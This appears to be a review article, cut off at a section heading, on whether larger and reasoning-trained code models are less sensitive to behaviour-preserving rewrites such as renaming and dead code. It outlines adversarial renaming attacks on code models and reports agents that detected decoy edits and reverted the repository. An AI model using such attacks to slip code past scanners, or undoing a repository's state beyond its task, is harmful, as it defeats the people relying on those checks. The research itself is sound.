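# Whether scale and reasoning training make code models less sensitive to superficial program changes

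## What a superficial program change is and how sensitivity to it is measured

A code model is a language model, or an earlier kind of neural network, that works on computer programs. It may predict what a function does, locate a faulty line or repair a bug in a large project. Programmers can write the same computation in many ways, and researchers have long noticed that a model's answer can depend on which way they chose. For example, code2vec is a neural network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. In *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020) gave it two copies of a method that differed only in the name of one variable. It correctly predicted `compareTo` when the variable was named `other`, but predicted `getCount` when the variable was named `var0`.

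Developers have since built far larger models and trained them on far more code. More recently, they have trained models to reason by writing out intermediate steps before answering. Researchers disagree about how much either change has reduced the weakness. The answer matters because, as Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Jagged Frontier*, a model whose results change with the look of the code may do worse on real projects than its test scores suggest, and may be relying on surface patterns instead of following what the program does.

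### One function, four ways of writing it

This Python function counts how many numbers in a list are larger than a limit:

```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    total = 0
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] > limit:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

For the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 4 it returns 3, since 8, 5 and 9 are above 4. Here it is with its two local variables renamed:

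```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    var0 = 0
    for var1 in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[var1] > limit:
            var0 = var0 + 1
    return var0
```

Here a `while` loop replaces the `for` loop:

```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    total = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(numbers):
        if numbers[i] > limit:
            total = total + 1
        i = i + 1
    return total
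```

And here the function contains dead code, meaning lines that never run:

```python
def count_above(numbers, limit):
    total = 0
    if False:
        total = total - 1
    for i in range(len(numbers)):
        if numbers[i] > limit:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

All four return 3 for that list and limit, and they agree on every other list of numbers too.

A superficial change is a rewrite that alters a program's text but not its behaviour on any input. Researchers call this a "semantics-preserving transformation", where semantics means what a program does rather than how it reads. Mahmud and colleagues require that, on every possible input, both programs return the same value or raise the same error, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both finish or neither does. A variant is a program made from an original by one or more superficial changes.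 Sensitivity is how much a model's answers or success change between originals and variants, and low sensitivity is called robustness.

Preserving a program's behaviour is harder than it looks. If the original function had looped with `for n in numbers`, it would also have accepted a set, and the `while` version would have crashed on one because Python sets have no positions. Renaming the parameter `limit` would break any caller who writes `limit=4`. Published studies make similar mistakes. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, took 39 supposedly safe changes from the shared code of four earlier publications, applied them to real C and C++ functions and read up to 20 results for each by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 altered behaviour. One bad case was enough to fail a change, so the count does not show how many variants in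 the earlier work were faulty. Still, some failures that researchers attributed to models may have come from programs whose behaviour had changed.

In the same survey, Hort and colleagues counted 94 different changes across 28 publications; 25 of the publications renamed variables, 12 added dead code and 9 turned `for` loops into `while` loops. Researchers rename variables in different ways. Rabin and colleagues used neutral placeholders like `var0`. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, drew common names at random from 50 large Python projects, so the new names looked ordinary but had nothing to do with the program. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, chose misleading names, such as `index` for a variable that holds a count, and also added misleading comments. This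 last treatment probably does the most harm, and a figure for "renaming" is hard to interpret without knowing which treatment was used.

### How researchers check that a variant is equivalent

*LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) notes that program equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave alike. Suppose a tool could. To learn whether a program P finishes on an input x, one would write a new program that runs P on x and then returns 0, and use the tool to compare it with a program that returns 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P finishes on x, so the tool would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

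So researchers write rules that should preserve a program's behavior, then test the changed programs. Spiess and colleagues ran each variant on the original input and compared the outputs. This is a weak check on equivalence, but it suits their purpose because they asked models only about that input, and the correct answer had not changed. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 kinds of change at every possible place in three Python projects, reran the projects' nearly 43,000 tests, and got the same result on every test. They note that this does not prove equivalence, since tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

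A variant of a buggy program has to keep the bug. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) expects an equivalent variant to fail the same tests as the original.

Tests can also miss changes in behavior. Rabbi and Yang (2026) used eight kinds of change to create the variants in *HEJ-Robust*, a set of buggy Java programs and their variants. One inserts a line that prints the word "log". Their tests check only returned values, so nothing fails, but printing is a side effect, so the change is not superficial under the strict definition. Another wraps a statement so that the program silently ignores any error. Neither matters much for scoring repairs, but a model could reasonably treat such an edit as a real difference.

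### The tasks

Researchers have measured sensitivity on many tasks, and four of them carry most of the recent evidence.

In output prediction, the model receives a program and an input and must state what the program returns, without running it. For the function above, the correct answer is 3 for every version. The problems usually come from CRUXEval (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. Each function comes with an input and the output it produces. A language model wrote the functions, and the researchers kept only short ones that a good programmer could work through in a minute or so without extra memory.

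Fault localisation means naming the line that causes a bug. Haroon and colleagues planted simple faults, such as a loop that stops one step early, in working Python and Java programs. They gave each model the faulty program and a description of what the program should do. Whenever a model named the right line, they changed the code around the fault and asked the same model again.

In program repair, the model must also write the fix. Rabbi and Yang produced 1,450 variants of 164 short Java programs with hand-made bugs. They gave each model ten attempts per bug and counted a bug as fixed if at least one attempt passed all the tests.

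Repository-level issue fixing is the closest of the four to a programmer's job. A repository is the full set of files in a software project, and an issue is a bug report or feature request from a user. SWE-bench, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), contains 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model must edit the project so that hidden tests for the issue pass and the older tests still pass.

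Most published scores come from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers vetted in 2024. OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited, all of which its o3 model had often failed, were flawed. It also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI now recommends a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and Mahmud and colleagues drew on both sets.

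Mahmud and colleagues made variants by rewriting scattered places across a repository, always including the files that the correct fix touches and never the tests. The rewrites changed a median of about 7% of the lines. Some added decoys, which are pieces of dead code containing a word from the issue, so they turn up when the model searches the project for that word. The researchers limited the number of decoys because, with too many, the models often detected the tampering and restored the repository to its earlier state.

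### The kinds of model

These studies cover several kinds of model. An encoder model, such as CodeBERT, described in *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022), turns code into vectors (lists of numbers) for classification and does not write text. A generative model writes text or code piece by piece, so it can state an output or propose a fix. A reasoning model is a generative model trained, usually by reinforcement learning or on another model's reasoning, to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Given a variant, it can trace the program line by line. An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools to search files and run tests.

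The harness is the software that gives an agent its tools and runs its loop. Mahmud and colleagues call it the scaffold, and the AI company Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the loop and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions around the model. The same model can run in different harnesses, so a result for an agent applies to the model and harness together.

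### The measures

Write A for a model's accuracy on the originals and V for its accuracy on the variants. Three common-sense comparisons follow.

- drop in points = A − V
- relative drop = (A − V) / A
- error ratio = (1 − V) / (1 − A)

If a model's success rate falls from 60% to 54%, the drop is 6 points, and the relative drop is 6/60, or 10% of its original successes. Its error rate rises from 40% to 46%, so the error ratio is 46/40, or 1.15, which means 15% more mistakes.

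The three measures can lead to different conclusions, most of all for very weak and very strong models. Rabbi and Yang report drops of "over 50%", but these are relative. The first in their results is a fall from 14.53% to 6.54%, or 8 points. A strong model that goes from 98% to 96% loses only 2 points and about 2% of its successes, but makes twice as many mistakes.

Averages also hide how the failures are spread. Strict robustness deals with this by giving credit for a program only if the model is right on every variant of it:

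- strict robustness = programs answered correctly on every variant / all programs

Suppose each program has ten variants and the model gets 95% of all variants right. Strict robustness is the share of programs for which the model gets every variant right. If its mistakes all fall on the same few programs, strict robustness is also 95%. If they fall at random, it is 0.95¹⁰, or roughly 60%. The measure can therefore drop as researchers add variants, and two strict scores are comparable only when the number of variants is the same. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced such a measure in *ReCode*, a benchmark where models complete functions from altered prompts. Spiess and colleagues define a similar one over different inputs to one program, so their strict scores measure something different.

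Relative drops reported on ReCode are also not always comparable, because papers define V differently. Wang and colleagues use the strict score as V, whereas *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses the ordinary pass rate. If the model that fell from 60% to 54% had a strict score of 45%, its relative drop would be 25% by the first formula and 10% by the second.

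These measures all depend on whether answers are right. Rabin and colleagues instead counted the share of variants on which the answer changed at all, which catches changes that cancel out in an average. Hort and colleagues used their 16 remaining safe changes to test two small models that label functions as vulnerable or not. The label flipped in 49% of cases, and the flips were split almost evenly between the two directions.

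An agent may fix an issue on one run and fail on the next even when nothing has changed, so a single failure on a variant is weak evidence of sensitivity. Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, then compared the two success rates. The design of Haroon and colleagues is more exposed to chance. They kept only faults that the model had already found, so accuracy on the originals is 100% by construction and can only go down. A model whose answers vary between runs would score lower even if they had repeated the original programs unchanged.

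There are three views of what the evidence shows. The first is that sensitivity fades as models grow larger, train on more varied code and learn to reason. The second is that a small but measurable sensitivity persists even in the strongest models and agents. The third is that single edits like the ones above stop mattering, but several changes at once, or the restructuring that programmers do every day, still cause failures.

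## The case that sensitivity fades as models grow larger and newer

The argument that sensitivity fades starts from training data. Millions of training programs include the same computation written in many forms. One program may count with a `for` loop and a variable named `total`, while another uses a `while` loop and a variable named `n`. A model can best predict the next piece of code in all of these programs by tracking the counter's value, which they have in common. It should therefore learn, without separate training, that names and loop styles don't change the result. A larger model with more training data should learn more of this invariance, meaning that it treats equivalent programs alike.

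Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cited by Rabin and colleagues, confirmed part of this by adding equivalent programs to the training data, which made neural models of code less sensitive to superficial changes. The claim about scale also assumes that ordinary code already contains enough variety to have the same effect.

But a model that learns well from ordinary code will also learn to rely on names, because programmers who name a variable `total` nearly always keep a sum in it. More data could therefore make a model less dependent on names or better at exploiting them.

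### Where the models started

Rabin and colleagues tested three neural networks on naming Java methods, including the code2vec network that changed its answer when one variable was renamed `var0`. Code2vec and its successor code2seq represent a method as a set of paths through its syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. The third network, GGNN (gated graph neural network), uses a graph that also records how values flow from one line to another. All three predate today's large language models.

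Rabin and colleagues trained each network three times, once on code from 9 projects, once on 800 and once on 9,000. They applied six kinds of rewrite to the test methods, such as renaming a variable, swapping two independent statements or turning a `switch` into an `if`. Changing one place at a time gave them 2.8 million variants. The prediction changed on 26% to 73% of the variants, depending on the network, the training set and the rewrite.

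Those rates overstate the damage, because the networks were often wrong to begin with. When code2vec had trained on 9,000 projects, renaming one variable changed 42% of its predictions, but in almost nine out of ten of those cases it merely swapped one wrong name for another. It is more telling to ask how often a correct prediction became wrong. Their detailed counts give these rates for a single renaming:

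| Network | Trained on 9 projects | Trained on 800 projects | Trained on 9,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| code2seq | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| GGNN | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The code2vec and code2seq results come close to a direct test of the data argument, since the network design stays the same and only the training set grows. Sensitivity falls for both models, and halves for code2vec, but each training set came with its own test projects (a single project for the smallest), so some of the fall may come from easier test methods. GGNN shows no such trend. It was already less sensitive after training on 9 projects than the other two were after 9,000, which suggests that giving a network the flow of values directly did more to reduce sensitivity than extra data did.

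Other researchers of the period looked for the most damaging change they could find. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2020), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, GGNN and another graph network on Java and C# programs. Training normally uses gradients to work out how to change a network's weights so that the right answer becomes more likely. Yefet and colleagues instead held the weights fixed and used gradients to work out how to change the input so that a wrong answer became more likely, then picked a real variable name that moved the input in that direction. The attack forced some wrong prediction in up to 94% of attempts, and a specific wrong prediction they had chosen in up to 89%.

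Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) brought this kind of attack to encoder models in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. Their attack, ALERT, needs only the model's outputs. A language model proposes replacement names that would look natural in the program. ALERT then tries them out, starting with the variables that matter most to the model's answer, and keeps the replacements that lower its confidence in the correct label. If this fails, a genetic algorithm recombines the most promising sets of names. The success rate is the share of attacked programs for which ALERT found a renaming that made the model wrong:

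| Task | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Label a function as vulnerable or not | 53.6% | 77.0% |
| Decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Identify a program's author | 35.8% | 61.5% |

GraphCodeBERT is newer than CodeBERT, and its training added information about how values flow through a program. It was much less sensitive to superficial changes than CodeBERT when comparing two pieces of code, but clearly more sensitive on the other two tasks. Yang and colleagues also trained both models further on the programs that had fooled them, which raised their accuracy on such programs by 88% and 92%. Training on varied forms of a program therefore makes models less sensitive, at least to the kinds of change in the training examples.

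### The same questions for seventeen models

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 17 generative models of different sizes, all released in 2024, on the same program variants, which makes it possible to see whether size helps. The models answered 1,279 output-prediction questions, 800 based on the short functions in CRUXEval and 479 from LiveCodeBench, which draws on 85 solutions that people submitted to the programming-puzzle site LeetCode.

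Lam and colleagues first stripped comments from every program and standardised its layout. Then they applied three kinds of structural change:

- *Renaming* replaces the names of functions, parameters and variables with placeholders such as `f` and `Var_1`.
- *Rewritten conditions* wrap a test such as `a > b` in a roundabout but equivalent expression.
- *Garbage code* adds global variables that share a name with local ones, branches that never run, and functions that would loop forever if anything called them.

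A fourth condition combines all three. Here is what such a combined change could do to the counting function `count_above`:

```python
Var_1 = 24

def f(Var_1, Var_2):
    def funct1():
        while True:
            pass
    Var_3 = 0
    while 0:
        Var_5 = Var_1
    for Var_4 in range(len(Var_1)):
        if (lambda: Var_1[Var_4] > Var_2)():
            Var_3 = Var_3 + 1
    return Var_3
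```

The function still returns 3 for the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 4. The variable set to `24` on the first line has no effect, because the parameter of the same name hides it. Lam and colleagues ran each variant on its input to confirm that the answer had not changed.

They also added three kinds of misleading text: comments that misdescribe the code, print statements that do the same, and a comment that gives a plausible but wrong answer. The false comments are superficial changes, though the print statements strictly are not. A model misled by either is making a different mistake from one that fails to follow rearranged code.

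Across the 17 models, the published paper reports an average relative drop of 23.2% when models answer without writing out any steps, and 13.8% with chain of thought. The average gives equal weight to the combined structural change and each of the three kinds of misleading text, so false statements account for three quarters of its weight. The scores of individual models come from the study's preprint, *CODECRASH* by Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025). The table below lists the models that can be compared by size or version. The number in a Llama or Qwen name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish sizes, but they sell GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash as the smaller and cheaper members of their families.

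| Model | Accuracy on originals | Relative drop, combined structural change | Relative drop, average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% | 29.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o | 68.8% | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 57.7% | 28.9% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 22.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 22.2% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 18.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 18.6% | 14.2% |
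| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.6% | 18.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | 35.3% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | 36.1% | 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | 25.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 24.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7% | 16.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.2% | 21.1% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.4% | 36.6% | 31.2% |

The last column is the best evidence that sensitivity fades. Within the GPT, Claude, Llama and Qwen families, every step up in size lowers the average relative drop. Lam and colleagues conclude that larger models, newer versions and models specialised for code are all more robust. They asked each question three times and the scores rarely varied by more than one percentage point, so the sampling is fairly solid.

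Gemini is a substantial exception to this pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro loses a larger share of its accuracy than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash is newer than both and more accurate on the original programs, yet its relative drop under the combined structural change is the largest of all 17 models. By contrast, the newer Llama is less sensitive. Llama 3.3 loses 15.9% of its accuracy on average, compared with 22.4% for Llama 3.1 of the same size. Specialising in code helps only slightly. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a version of Qwen trained further on code, has an average relative drop of 22.3%, compared with 23.1% for the general model of the same size.

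A comparison of the table's last two columns shows that the average improves by 8 points from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.1 405B, while the loss to structural change barely changes, from 18.7% to 18.6%. Nearly all the improvement comes from better resistance to misleading text. The loss to false comments, for instance, falls from 22.5% to 9.6%. The newer Llama 3.3 likewise resists false comments and print statements far better than its predecessor but handles rearranged code no better. In Llama, then, extra size beyond 70 billion parameters and a newer version both seem to have helped the model discount false remarks. The larger GPT and Claude models, by contrast, lose a clearly smaller share to structural change alone.

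Across model families, size and accuracy are poor predictors of structural sensitivity. Of the 17 models, Llama 3.1 8B is the least accurate on the original programs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the most accurate, scoring about twice as high. Under the combined structural change, their accuracy falls by 22.2% and 22.0% respectively. Differences in training probably explain why Llama models are comparatively insensitive to structural changes and Gemini 2.0 Flash is so sensitive.

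The results for single changes also suggest that exposure alone does not explain how models learn invariance. If it did, the strangest edits should do the most harm. Contorted conditions, which programmers hardly ever write, lowered the models' scores by only 1.6 points on average, while renaming lowered them by 4.6 points and garbage code by 6.5. A plausible explanation is that a contorted condition leaves all the useful information visible, whereas renaming removes hints and garbage code makes the relevant lines harder to find.

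### Points lost and share lost

The comparisons so far have used the relative drop in accuracy. On LiveCodeBench, with all structural changes combined, whether the larger model looks better or worse depends on whether the drop is measured in absolute or relative terms. GPT-4o falls 18.3 points from 64.5%, and GPT-4o-mini falls 17.0 points from 53.2%. GPT-4o therefore loses more points but a smaller share of its original accuracy, 28.4% compared with 31.9%.

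When A is a model's accuracy on the original programs and D is its drop in accuracy after the changes, both written as fractions, the relative drop is D / A and the error ratio is 1 + D / (1 − A). If larger models have a higher A but the same D, their relative drop is smaller and their error ratio is larger. A model family whose drop in points never changed would therefore seem to become less sensitive by one measure and more sensitive by the other.

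This is roughly what happens on LiveCodeBench. The table compares the smallest and largest models in four families, and the two Gemini 1.5 models, under the combined structural change:

| Smaller → larger model | Drop in points | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-4o | 17.0 → 18.3 | 31.9% → 28.4% | 1.36 → 1.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku → Sonnet | 21.5 → 25.2 | 36.9% → 34.1% | 1.51 → 1.96 |
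| Llama 3.1 8B → 405B | 6.8 → 8.6 | 19.7% → 16.9% | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → 72B | 12.8 → 13.9 | 30.9% → 25.2% | 1.22 → 1.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash → Pro | 5.6 → 13.0 | 12.7% → 23.2% | 1.10 → 1.30 |

In all five pairs, the larger model loses more points and has the higher error ratio, but in four of them it loses a smaller share of its accuracy. The gap in points lost between the GPT models is only about six questions out of 479. That is too small on its own to show that GPT-4o is more sensitive, but it does show that the larger model did not lose fewer questions.

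On CRUXEval, the larger GPT and Claude models lose fewer points than the smaller ones. GPT-4o loses 10.7 points compared with 16.0 for GPT-4o-mini, and Sonnet loses 10.5 compared with 13.8 for Haiku. However, the error ratio is 1.37 for both GPT models. The larger Llama model loses more, with a drop of 12.5 points at 405 billion parameters compared with 8.5 at 8 billion.

Names probably explain part of the difference between CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. Every function in CRUXEval already has the meaningless name `f`, and renaming lowers the models' scores there by 2.4 points on average. LiveCodeBench functions have descriptive names such as `minimumCost`, and renaming lowers scores by 8.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet loses 16.8 points to renaming on LiveCodeBench, while Haiku loses only 9.3. A stronger model may be better at recognising the puzzle from its name or guessing what the function should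 return, and so lose more when the name is removed. This is the opposite of the pattern on ordinary code, and in the Claude pair it seems to outweigh the gain in invariance.

Of the three measures, the relative drop is arguably the fairest test of whether a model's understanding survives a rewrite, since it approximates the chance that the model can no longer answer a question it could answer before. By that measure, CodeCrash supports a size effect within most families. The drop in points is more relevant to how many extra failures messy code will cause, and it shows little sign of a size effect on LiveCodeBench. Some other comparisons show no size effect.

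### Why the old and new rates do not form one falling curve

The headline figures of up to 94% in 2020, up to 77% in 2022 and 23.2% in 2025 measure different quantities, so their decline doesn't by itself show steady progress.

Yefet and colleagues and Yang and colleagues searched for a name that would break the model, and counted the attack as a success if they found one. Rabin and colleagues and Lam and colleagues applied changes chosen without regard to the model's reaction. Rabin and colleagues drew this line themselves, noting that they did not generate adversarial examples. The difference can be enormous. Suppose that a randomly chosen new name makes a model fail on a given program with probability p, and that a search tries k names, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one of them works is

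- 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model fails on 5% of random renamings, a search that tries 50 independent renamings will find a failure about 92% of the time, so even a modest search would make the model look very fragile. Real failures cluster on particular programs, which lowers this figure, but a search guided by the model's responses finds failures more often than random tries do, which raises it. The success rate of a search is in effect one minus strict robustness, measured over every name the search tried.

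Two studies from 2020 tested roughly similar kinds of model with different methods and got very different results. In one, a single neutral renaming made code2vec lose between 17% and 34% of its correct predictions, depending on its training data. In the other, Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec and two graph networks, with success rates of up to 94%. The two teams trained their networks separately, so the comparison is rough, but a change of method alone can evidently produce a difference as large as the supposed progress from 2020 to 2025.

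Other differences also complicate the comparison. Rabin and colleagues counted every changed prediction in their headline rates, whereas Lam and colleagues reported the net loss of accuracy. The amount of rewriting also matters. With the largest training set, code2vec changed its prediction on 46% of methods when Rabin and colleagues renamed a quarter of the variables and on 57% when they renamed three quarters. CodeCrash renames all of them. The tasks differ too. A model that predicts method names has some reason to react to variable names, because they are evidence of what a programmer would call the method, but they have no bearing on what a program returns.

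A search and a random sample also serve different purposes. Someone hiding malicious code from an automated scanner will look for wording that works, so the worst-case rate is the relevant one, and low sensitivity to random renaming offers no assurance. A programmer whose colleagues have different coding habits will encounter something closer to the random rate.

A fair comparison across generations of models would test them all with the same procedure. Rabin and colleagues did this for two old designs across three training sets and found that sensitivity fell. CodeCrash does it for models from a single year and finds that, in most families, larger models are less sensitive in relative terms, partly because they are better at ignoring false comments. Both results are consistent with the view that sensitivity fades, but neither covers the years from encoder models to agents. The newest evidence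 for that view is that renaming alone, the simplest edit, barely affects frontier agents on security puzzles.

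## The case that size does not reduce sensitivity

Larger models learn more about both what programs do and what they usually look like. On ordinary code, both kinds of knowledge lead to the same answer. On an unusual program they can conflict, and a model that expects the usual version more strongly may be harder to correct. If so, extra parameters and training data could leave sensitivity unchanged or even increase it.

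McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, used a public contest to collect tests in which the prompt contradicts what a language model learned in training. They argue that larger models rely more heavily on their training and so do worse on such tests. This pattern, in which results get worse as models get larger, is called inverse scaling. One winning test, Redefine, told the model to treat π as 462 and then asked for the first digit of π, which should be 4. On 1,244 questions that redefined symbols and words like this, the largest model in every series they tested did worse than the smallest.

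A larger model could be more or less sensitive, as a calculation with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that training makes the usual meaning of Python's `print` 1,000 times likelier for a model than any other meaning. A line in the program then redefines `print`, which makes the new meaning 100 times likelier relative to the usual one. The usual meaning is still 10 times likelier, so the model gets it wrong. A larger model might start at 10,000 to 1. Unless it also gives the line at least ten times as much weight, it will be more confident in the wrong meaning than the smaller model was. Whether sensitivity rises or falls with size therefore depends on which grows faster, the expectation from training or the weight the model gives to the program.

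### Swapping `len` and `print`

The best-known test of this argument on code comes from Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*. Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. In their example, the first line swaps two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After that line, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The body of the function should therefore be `len(print(x))`, although a programmer would normally write `print(len(x))`.

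Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public GitHub projects. Each had a description and used at least two built-in functions. They picked two of the built-ins at random, swapped them in a line at the top, and prepared two possible bodies. The correct body uses the swapped names. The incorrect one is the original body, which no longer does what the description asks for. They then calculated how probable each model considered each body. If G is the probability of the good body and B the probability of the bad one, then

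- loss = −log( G / (G + B) )

A model with no preference has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. When B is much larger than G, the loss is close to log(B / G), so it measures how strongly the model favours the wrong body.

Every model in this experiment favoured the wrong body on every function. To see whether size mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues correlated the logarithm of model size with the logarithm of average loss. A correlation near 1 means that loss rises steadily with size, and one near 0 means no straight-line relation.

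| Family | Developer and type | Correlation of size with loss |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | Meta, general text | 0.94 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, general text | 0.97 |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI, trained further to follow instructions | 0.94 |
| CodeGen-multi | Salesforce, several programming languages | 0.46 |
| CodeGen-mono | Salesforce, trained further on Python | 0.10 |
| FLAN-T5 | Google, general text | 0.01 |
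| Codex | OpenAI, code | −1.00 |

In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. Results for the CodeGen models, which were trained on much more code, were mostly flat across sizes. The Codex figure is meaningless because it covers only two model sizes, and two points always lie on a straight line.

CodeGen's "mono" models are its "multi" models with extra training on Python, and they did worse on the swap. More exposure to ordinary Python seems to have strengthened the models' association between `print` and its usual behavior.

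However, only the models' confidence got worse with size. Every model chose the wrong body every time, so the larger ones made no more mistakes than the smaller ones. The experiment is strong evidence that no model size available in early 2023 solved the problem, and weaker evidence that larger models behave worse in ways a user would notice.

The swap is a form of renaming, because a function with the swap line and the corrected body behaves like the original function without the line, except in rare code that looks up functions by their names as text. The swap is harsher than the renaming in most studies because calling the printing function `len` gives a false hint, while calling a variable `var0` only removes one. The models also had to judge how to write code under the new names, whereas output prediction only requires reading it. Few programmers would swap two built-ins, although Miceli-Barone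 and colleagues note that some popular libraries redefine them.

They also showed both complete versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Anthropic's two Claude models of the time were right in 10% to 18% of cases, and the larger one did better. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right in less than 4%.

### Later models and swapped operators

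Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to operators and tested 11 newer models in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Each model received a program in a reduced version of C and formal rules stating what every symbol does, and had to give the final value of each variable.

In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of common operators, so that `+` subtracted and `>` meant "less than". Under these rules, `count_above` would return −1 for the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 4, because only the number 3 would pass the test and `total + 1` would subtract one from zero. A model that read the symbols in the usual way would answer 3. In another condition, the researchers replaced the operators and keywords with characters from Caucasian Albanian, a rare ancient script, and defined each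 character in the rules.

Swapping the operators is the reverse of a superficial change, because the program's text stays the same while its behaviour changes. It is still relevant to the argument, since a model that relies on what the text usually means fails in both cases. Using rare characters is closer to ordinary renaming.

Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked whether the models understood the notation by asking them to match rules with plain descriptions. Most did this almost perfectly, so they later failed mainly at applying the rules. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs adapted by hand from coding problems, with a median length of 19 lines. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 wrote out their steps. DeepSeek made the "R1 Distill" models by training Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its larger R1 model.

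| Model | Usual rules | Swapped operators | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 77% | 8% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 3% | 56% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 81% | 2% | 40% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 88% | 2% | 58% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
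| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

Among the models with published sizes, more parameters barely helped with swapped operators. Qwen2.5 improved from 2% to 8% when its size more than doubled, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models scored 2% and 3%. QwQ, with only 32 billion parameters, reached 71%, so training evidently mattered more than size here. These scores are for rules written in K, a notation that describes execution in fairly large steps. QwQ fell to 7% when Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the same rules in a notation with much smaller steps.

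The rare characters hurt every model in the table less than the swapped operators did, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled both almost perfectly. The argument about expectations predicts this, because a plus sign has a strong usual meaning for the model to fall back on and an unfamiliar character has none. Writing out steps did not fix the problem. It raised Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 27% to 70% under the usual rules but lowered it from 6% to 2% with swapped operators.

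Gemini's results are the main counterexample because they show that a model can set aside the usual meanings of operators when the program is short. But on machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was only 69% under the usual rules and fell to 26% when the operators were swapped.

A follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026), made the task easier by asking models only whether a program would run or stop with an error, and which rule an invalid program broke. The open coding models it tested still relied on the usual meanings, and they did especially badly when operators had new meanings or new characters. Having to write out a long sequence of steps cannot explain these results, because the required answer is very short. The follow-up tested no closed frontier models, so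 it doesn't show whether successors to Gemini 2.5 Pro have kept its advantage.

The contest results also show that a trend among small models may not hold for larger ones. On a logic test that McKenzie and colleagues ran, most model series fell from nearly 100% correct to nearly 0% as the models grew, yet GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. They call this fall and recovery U-shaped scaling. In the earlier calculation, recovery would begin when the weight a model gives to the prompt starts to grow faster than its expectations. On another test, which asked for a famous quotation with a changed ending, GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that the contest's tasks showed little inverse scaling when reasoning models thought for longer, which suggests that extra size and extra thinking lead to different failures.

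### DeepSeek-Coder at three sizes

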